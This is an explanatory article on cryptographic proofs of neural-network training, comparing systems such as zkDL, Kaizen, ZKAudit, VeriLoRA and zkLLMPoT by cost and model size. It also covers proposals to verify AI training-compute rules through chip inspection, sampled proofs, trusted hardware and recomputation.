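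Proving inference covers only the forward pass, which runs data through the network to produce an output. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how much the loss would change with each weight (the gradient). If a layer multiplies its inputs A by weights W, the backward pass takes the gradient G from the layer above and computes two more products. One combines A with G to give the gradient for the weights, and the other combines G with W to give the gradient for the layer below. The prover must therefore prove three large matrix products per layer instead of one, plus the derivatives of the non-linear functions.

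Updates also need more precise arithmetic than inference. Suppose the prover represents numbers as multiples of 1/256, as in the earlier inference example. If a weight has a gradient of 0.05 and the learning rate is 0.01, the update is 0.0005. That is 0.128 of a unit, which rounds to zero, so the weight doesn't change. With units of 1/32,768, the same update is about 16 units.

Many optimisers carry extra state from one step to the next. AdamW, a common choice for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, so a prover would have to commit to each weight and both its averages, and prove that it updated all three correctly. Garg and colleagues' system, like Kaizen and ZKAudit below, avoids this by proving training with plain gradient descent.

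Finally, the prover has to show that each step starts with the weights the previous step produced, which the verifier can check by comparing the commitments to those weights. A run of 10,000 steps needs 10,000 linked proofs unless the prover combines them. With recursive proofs, each proof also shows that the previous one was valid, so the last proof covers the whole run.

### From logistic regression to 13 billion parameters

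Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression, a simple classifier with about a thousand weights, on 262,144 records. The prover spent 518 seconds on the part that depends on the model and 3,690 seconds on checks of the data, which can be reused for another model. Plain training takes about one second, so the two parts together took roughly 4,200 times as long. The proof can be nearly 350 megabytes.

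Those figures improved on an earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model with a standard succinct argument, which ran out of memory at 2,000 data points. Garg and colleagues avoided the memory problem by having the prover simulate a computation shared among several imaginary parties, commit to what each party saw, and open a random selection of the commitments. The prover can do this piece by piece without holding the whole run in memory.

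zkDL handles a neural network of about 10 million parameters. Its main difficulty was ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For each input, the prover supplies the absolute value and a bit for the sign. An input of −3 becomes 3 and 0, from which simple arithmetic recovers the input, the output of zero and the zero gradient passed back.

Since the prover commits to these values at every layer, it no longer has to prove the layers in order. Sun and colleagues stack similar operations from many layers and training steps, then prove them together. On an A100 GPU with a batch of 16, this reduced the proving time from 45 seconds per step to 0.83 seconds when they stacked 16 steps. A step proved alone takes 6 seconds, so the widely quoted figure of under one second applies only to proofs that cover many steps.

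Kaizen is about a thousand times slower for a model of nearly the same size. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) introduced it in the preprint *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, where an iteration took 22 minutes for VGG-11, an image network with 10.1 million parameters, at a batch size of 16. A later version reduced this to 882 seconds.

There are several reasons for the gap. zkDL's network is fully connected, so it uses each weight in one multiplication per input. VGG-11 is convolutional and applies the same small filters at up to 1,024 positions in a 32-by-32-pixel image, so its parameter count understates how much computation it needs. Kaizen's proofs are also recursive, so it must prove a verifier's computation as well as the training. Finally, stacking on a GPU makes zkDL about 54 times faster.

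The extra work gives Kaizen a far more convenient proof. For a run of 10,000 iterations, the published rates imply:

| | zkDL, stacking 1,024 steps | Kaizen |
|---|---|---|
| Proving time | 2.4 hours | 102 days |
| Data sent to the verifier | 82 megabytes | 1.6 megabytes |
| Checking time | 30 minutes | 0.13 seconds |

The 102 days come from 10,000 iterations at 882 seconds each, or 8.82 million seconds. At 16 images per iteration, the run would use only 160,000 images, just over three passes through CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training pictures. More machines could shorten the wait but would not reduce the total computation, which is one reason proposals for the largest runs call for proving only a sample of steps.

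Unlike these two systems, ZKAudit proves softmax, the function that classifiers normally use in training to turn scores into probabilities. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) applied ZKAudit to MobileNet v2, an image model with 3.5 million parameters. Each iteration used a single image and took 328 seconds at the highest precision, or 47.5 seconds at one-eighth of that precision. If the time grew in proportion to batch size, a batch of 16 would take nearly an hour and a half at the highest precision.

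The higher precision kept accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training on three image datasets. ZKAudit also uses a public source of randomness to order the data, so the developer cannot choose a favorable order. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used the measured steps to estimate the price of proving a whole run, but did not generate such a proof. Their estimates start at $282 for accuracy within one point of ordinary training.

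So far, proofs of language model training have covered only fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a system, since renamed VeriLoRA, that proves low-rank fine-tuning of models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. The base model stays fixed, so the prover can skip the gradients for its weights, but it must still prove the forward and backward passes through every layer. Proving one step on a single training example took 122 to 249 seconds on an A100. Commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds, which was longer than the proving time for every model tested.

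Proving a training step is usually said to take about 1,000 times as long as running it. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 times for an example of 64 tokens and 11,100 times for one of 2,048 tokens. At the longer length, each step took 253 seconds to prove, so fine-tuning on a thousand examples one at a time would need about three days of proving. Checking took 40 seconds per step, compared with the 2.2 seconds that Liao and colleagues reported for a model of that size. VeriLoRA produces separate proofs for each step, so verifying a whole run also takes substantial time.

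Xia and colleagues also list a newer system, VFT, which reportedly takes 17 to 31 seconds per fine-tuning step on two to four GPUs, though its developers did not report the size of the model. VFT folds the proofs of all steps into one certificate.

### Proving a property of the run

ZKAudit has a second stage for property claims. Once the developer has proved that the committed weights came from the committed dataset, an auditor can send any function of the weights and dataset, and the developer returns the result with a proof. A function that checks for copyrighted pictures, for example, compares features of every training image with features of the rightsholder's work. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of this audit at $108 for a set of 1,020 flower photographs.

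The answer is only as reliable as the function that computes it. An image will pass if its extracted features are different enough, and the proof cannot show that the data is free of poisoning. The developer also has to reveal the model's architecture, and may refuse a function that would expose too much, since even a function that prints the whole dataset is valid.

Other systems prove that training was differentially private, which limits the influence of any single example on the final weights. At each step, the developer must cap the size of every example's gradient and then add random noise. VeriDP proves that both were done for models of up to 11.2 million parameters, reportedly taking 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one processor core. An older system, Confidential-DPproof, took around 100 hours for a logistic regression with 41,000 weights, and its verifier had to stay online throughout.

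### Proving the outcome with zkLLMPoT

Released in October 2026, zkLLMPoT leaves the training run out of the proof altogether. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, prove how well a finished language model predicts text that an auditor chooses:

1. The auditor picks the measure, normally the loss on the next token, and the range of values it will accept.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
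3. The auditor chooses test sequences and sends them.
4. The developer runs the committed model on them and proves the resulting loss.

The order of steps 2 and 3 makes the score meaningful, because a developer who knew the test first could train the model on it. For the same reason, an auditor needs new sequences for the next version of the model.

The differences such a test has to detect are fairly large. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which further training on biomedical text reduced the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. The auditor can also compare the loss on two groups of texts to test fairness, or look for an unusually low loss on one document, a common sign that the model has memorised it.

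For a sequence of 512 tokens, the reported proving time is 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for 13 billion. Verification takes less than half a second. Liang and colleagues calculated these times by adding up the times for individual operations, without running complete proofs of real models. They timed the operations on synthetic data of the right dimensions and estimated some of the non-linear ones from measurements at other sizes. The times exclude commitments. Committing to the weights takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models and is needed only once, but every audit requires new commitments to the intermediate results.

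The time required grows with the length of the test but does not depend on how long training lasted. At the reported rates, 1,000 sequences would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models and about 36 hours for the largest.

zkLLMPoT does not prove an execution claim in Garg and colleagues' sense, despite having "proof of training" in its full title, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge the difference. A developer could have copied the weights from a rival or trained them on forbidden data, and the proof would still be valid. The proof could still be enough for a buyer who only wants to know whether a model is good at medical text.

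The systems divide as follows:

| System | Claim | Largest model | Reported cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Execution | No fixed limit | Re-running selected steps | Depends on the verifier's budget |
| Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud | Execution, mainly the data | No fixed limit | Tests on checkpoints and data | Experiments with known attacks |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Execution | 117M | Repeating the run | Measured replay |
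| Garg and colleagues | Execution | About 1,000 weights | 4,208 s for the run, without the offline phase | Measured |
| zkDL | Execution | 10M | 0.83 s per step | Measured, steps stacked |
| Kaizen | Execution | 10.1M | 882 s per step | Measured |
| ZKAudit | Execution, then property | 3.5M | 328 s per one-image step | Measured; whole runs estimated |
| VeriLoRA | Execution, fine-tuning only | 13B | 122–249 s per step, plus commitments | Measured |
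| VFT | Execution, fine-tuning only | Not reported | 17–31 s per step | Developers' figures |
| VeriDP | Property | 11.2M | 0.34–8.5 s per example | Developers' figures |
| Confidential-DPproof | Property | 41,000 weights | About 100 hours | Developers' figures |
| zkLLMPoT | Outcome | 13B | 41–131 s per sequence | Sum of operator benchmarks |

A user who wants to trace an answer back to the training data needs several of these proofs, all referring to the same weights. Balan, Learney and Wood found in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) that nobody had yet built such a chain of proofs. Joining existing systems would take more work. For instance, VeriLoRA commits to weights with elliptic curves and FlashProve with hashes, so a developer using both would also have to prove that the two commitments contain the same model.

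## Proposals to enforce rules on AI training with proofs, 2023 to 2026

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations have extra duties, such as assessing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. Both rules relied on developers to report their own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check such reports.

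A developer could prove that one training run stayed below 10^25 operations and still evade the rule by carrying out a larger run without reporting it. Enforcement therefore has to cover undeclared runs too.

### Shavit's scheme for finding undeclared runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model of 2022), proposed to find such runs by inspecting chips:

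1. Governments keep a directory of who owns each AI chip. This is feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023.
2. At random moments, software built into each chip pauses it, copies the model weights in its memory to storage and logs a hash of them.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, with the data, settings and checkpoints, and gives the regulator hashes of it.
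4. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript behind each logged hash. Selected parts of the training are then re-run on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the inspectors never see the data or weights.

If the world had 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an Nvidia H100 and logging its weights every ten days on average, a developer would need at least 1,286 of them, or about one in 7,800, to perform 10^25 operations in 30 days. Inspectors would have to examine about 19,000 chips during those 30 days to have a 90 percent chance of finding one that logged the run. Shavit estimates that they would examine 232,000 chips a year, which would occupy about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

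Shavit set cryptographic proofs aside because existing ones were too inefficient to scale to the largest training runs. Re-running parts of a transcript takes much less computation but has the same weaknesses as proof-of-learning. The cheater is also stronger here, since it knows the true history of the run and may be willing to spend twice the cost of training to forge another. Shavit left how to design a secure transcript check as an open problem. The scheme also does not cover chips sold without the necessary security features, and it must exempt some chips because the software cannot reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modelling.

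### The estimated cost of proving a whole run

According to a later paper that disputes the estimate, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times the original computation. At that rate, proving a $100 million run would cost about $50 trillion, more than the annual GDP of the United States.

The true cost may be lower. The highest overhead that Xia and colleagues measured for fine-tuning, 11,100, would put it at about $1.1 trillion, although fine-tuning skips much of the work of full training. FlashProve's overhead of 70 to 95 would imply less than $10 billion, but that overhead is for inference and does not apply to training.

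In the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations but could do so after five years of serious effort. One scheme they considered workable relies on special-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for confidential checks. They assumed that developers would learn to spread training over many sites with little loss of efficiency, so any scheme would have to cover small data centres too.

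### The 2026 proposal to prove a sample

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argued that the enormous cost comes from how existing systems work and is avoidable. Their developer hashes values throughout the run but proves only a random sample of the computation. They designed the protocol for models like Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. It has six parts:

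1. **Commitments.** Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a specification of one training step, down to the order in which the GPUs add numbers. The specification stays private. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one step on them as specified.
2. **Hashes of intermediate values.** At every step, the GPUs hash six blocks of values in each layer, including its input and output. The developer publishes the resulting Merkle roots in a chain.
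3. **Network taps.** The auditor attaches devices to the links between servers, and these hash the traffic. Without them, a developer could publish consistent hashes for a computation that never took place.
4. **Random challenges.** The auditor commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it once the record is closed. This number selects the steps, layers and entries to check. The developer re-runs the selected steps from stored weights to recover the values.
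5. **Floating-point checks.** The developer proves that these values match the earlier hashes and that the sampled operations are correct, including the rounding. The proof represents each floating-point number by integers for its sign, exponent and digits.
6. **A compute counter.** Each step's proof adds the operations in that step to a running total and shows that the total is within a limit fixed in advance. If every step takes 10^20 operations and the limit is 10^25, the developer cannot prove any step after the 100,000th.

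The proofs come from a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that proves an ordinary program ran correctly. The program here is a public checker, so the developer never has to prove that the entire training code ran correctly.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that understated compute is especially easy to detect. A wider model would have a differently shaped tree of weights, and extra steps would produce extra network traffic. If a developer used ten times the declared data, nine-tenths of its steps would contain examples missing from the commitment, so two random checks would detect the violation 99 percent of the time. They estimate that checking only compute would cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run.

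### Why rounding rules out the matrix shortcut

Freivalds' comparison of A(Br) with Cr works in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it reject a product C = AB that a GPU computed as instructed. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, A is the row (100, 0.4, 0.4) and B is a column of three ones. Adding from left to right, the computer gets 100 for C, because it rounds away each 0.4. With r = 2, Cr is 200. But Br is a column of twos, so A(Br) is 200 + 0.8 + 0.8. The computer rounds this first to 201 and then to 202, which doesn't match Cr, so the test rejects C.

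Earlier systems avoid this by converting the model to integers, but then they prove a different calculation from the one the GPUs performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept this difference for inference. For training, they want evidence of what the GPUs computed, so their proof recomputes individual entries of C with the GPU's own rounding.

They need sampling because checking every entry of a matrix product would take too long. One matrix product in the 405-billion-parameter model has 2,048 × 16,384 entries, each a sum of 16,384 products. They estimate about 90 constraints (equations that the proof must satisfy) for each multiply-and-add step. Checking every entry would take about 5×10^13 constraints, or 14 hours at their assumed speed on 1,024 GPUs, while checking 4,605 entries would take about seven seconds.

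A newer version of sumcheck might restore some of the lost efficiency. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues (2025) replace the verifier's exact equality checks with checks that allow a small tolerance δ. If the prover's claimed sum is wrong by Δ, the chance of fooling the verifier shrinks as Δ grows relative to δ. An honest prover's rounding errors therefore pass and large errors very probably fail, but an error close to the tolerance may go undetected.

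A cheater can make a large error look slightly smaller in each round. In Bitan and colleagues' bound for real numbers, the smallest error that the verifier is guaranteed a good chance of catching grows exponentially with the number of variables times the degree of the polynomial. The proof may therefore need much more precise arithmetic than the training did. Bitan and colleagues leave the use of their protocol in larger proof systems to future work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a shortcut of this kind could cut their main proving cost by a factor of 10 to 100, but it would need commitments that also tolerate approximation.

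### Testing the numbers

If a fraction f of the entries in a block is wrong, k random checks miss them all with probability (1 − f)^k. With 4,605 checks, the auditor would miss an error rate of 1 percent with probability 10^-20. But the auditor would catch an error rate of 0.01 percent only 37 percent of the time, and in the matrix product above, that rate means more than 3,000 wrong entries. Whether so few wrong entries could help a cheater is an open question.

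Sampling whole steps gives weaker protection. If 1 percent of the steps are corrupt, a sample of 1,000 misses them all with probability 4.3×10^-5, but if only one step in 100,000 is corrupt, the same sample has a 1 percent chance of including it. One corrupt step could be enough to cheat seriously, for example by replacing the weights with ones trained elsewhere.

The headline cost of 2 to 10 percent is training-side overhead, meaning the extra cost to the run itself without proof generation. Most of it is an estimate:

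| Component | Share of a $100 million run | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making GPU results exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7B model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate for improved code; a tested version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Producing the sampled proofs | About 0.33% | Estimate; not part of the training-side overhead |

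Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below the earlier estimate, but this compares the overhead of a sampling scheme with the cost of proving everything. By their figures, proving one full step costs about $14,000, so proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. Even those proofs would check only a sample of the entries in each step. The $14,000 figure also assumes a step of 2,048 tokens. Steps in the largest runs process millions, and some of the sampled sums grow with the number of tokens.

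The 0.33 percent for proofs pays for ten full-step proofs and about 10,600 smaller checks. Proving a sample of 1,000 full steps would cost about $14 million, or 14 percent of the training budget.

The run could also need more storage than the table suggests. The weights from 100 steps take up 81 terabytes, but if the auditor reveals the selected steps only at the end of the run, the developer must be able to produce the weights from any step. Storing the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. The developer could instead rebuild them from occasional checkpoints, or the auditor could issue challenges during the run, though the second option needs its own security analysis.

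### What remains to be built

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, provided that researchers make progress on 13 open problems. Several concern ordinary features of large training runs:

- **Attention kernels.** These are the GPU programs that compute attention, the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to one another. Making their backward pass exactly repeatable slows it by 23 to 82 percent, with the largest penalty for long texts.
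- **Tensor parallelism.** Developers often split one matrix product among several GPUs in a server. The repeatable ways of combining the parts lose 64 to 89 percent of the communication speed for large transfers, and the network taps cannot see traffic inside a server.
- **Mixture-of-experts models.** The model decides during the run which of its parts will process each token, so the proof must cover those choices too.
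- **Reinforcement learning.** The model trains on its own outputs, which do not exist when the developer commits to the dataset.
- **Several data centres.** Different organisations may control the links between sites, and an auditor would need a trustworthy record from each.

The current protocol covers only the pre-training of dense models, in which every parameter processes every token. Hardware faults might also cause 100 to 1,000 silent errors in a run of this size, and these look just like small acts of cheating.

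They call proving backpropagation (the backward pass) the riskiest step, and they state in one passage that nobody has ever done it for a model with at least a million parameters. But Kaizen did so for an image network with 10.1 million. Their fuller description of the problem is narrower, requiring a transformer with at least a million parameters and gradients that match the GPU's floating-point output bit for bit. Kaizen does not solve that problem because it used a different kind of network and exact arithmetic on converted numbers.

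### What a valid proof leaves open

Even if all this worked, a proof could not rule out an undeclared training run elsewhere. Network taps record only the links where an auditor has installed them. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into accounting for all the computing in known data centres and making sure that nobody has hidden ones. They propose relying partly on whistleblowers and national intelligence agencies to detect hidden data centres. At a workshop in May 2026, Baker outlined a way to account for the computing in known data centres, in which a data centre answers challenges about the contents of its memory or proves that it has erased them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) lists this as a direction for future research.

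A proof also does not show that the data match the developer's description. A commitment fixes the contents of the files, but the developer could still label stolen novels "licensed medical texts". The developer could prove that a public classifier flagged few of the documents, but this evidence would be only as reliable as the classifier.

A correct count of operations is also weak evidence that a model is safe or unsafe, since small models can have dangerous abilities and large ones can be harmless. Ansari also notes that a developer can transfer abilities from a larger model into one trained below the threshold. The proof about the smaller run would be valid, but the regulator would miss the computing used to train the larger model.

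### Trusted hardware, recomputation and inspection

Trusted hardware is a chip with a protected area that signs a statement about the code it runs. It avoids the extra computation that cryptographic proofs require and can keep weights encrypted, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the keys. An owner with physical access may also be able to break the protection. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current versions are typically unsuitable for training the largest models. Ansari cites an estimate that chips able to count operations reliably would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

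Recomputation is cheaper than proof at these prices. If a $100 million run has 100,000 steps, each step costs about $1,000, so re-running 1,000 of them would cost about $1 million, compared with $14 million for full-step proofs. But the developer must put its data and weights on a computer that it trusts to keep them secret and that the auditor trusts to report the results correctly.

Inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips and look for signs of tampering, which proofs cannot do. But inspectors cannot watch every site continuously, and a visit alone will not reveal what a chip computed beforehand.

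| Method | Main cost | Confidentiality | Whom one must trust | Readiness in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled proofs | Proving, repeatable GPU results and taps | Data, weights and specification stay private | Makers of the taps and the proof software | Design with no full prototype |
| Trusted hardware | New or replaced chips | Good unless someone breaks the chip | Chip manufacturer | Research needed for large-scale training |
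| Recomputation | Re-running steps on a separate cluster | Depends on that cluster | Those who build and guard the cluster | Research needed for training |
| Physical inspection | Staff and access to sites | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment | Inspectors | Usable now |

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a design that combines these methods. Network taps record commitments to a data centre's work, and the auditor later asks to examine a random part of that work in a secure environment. The design relies on repeated recomputation for now and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.
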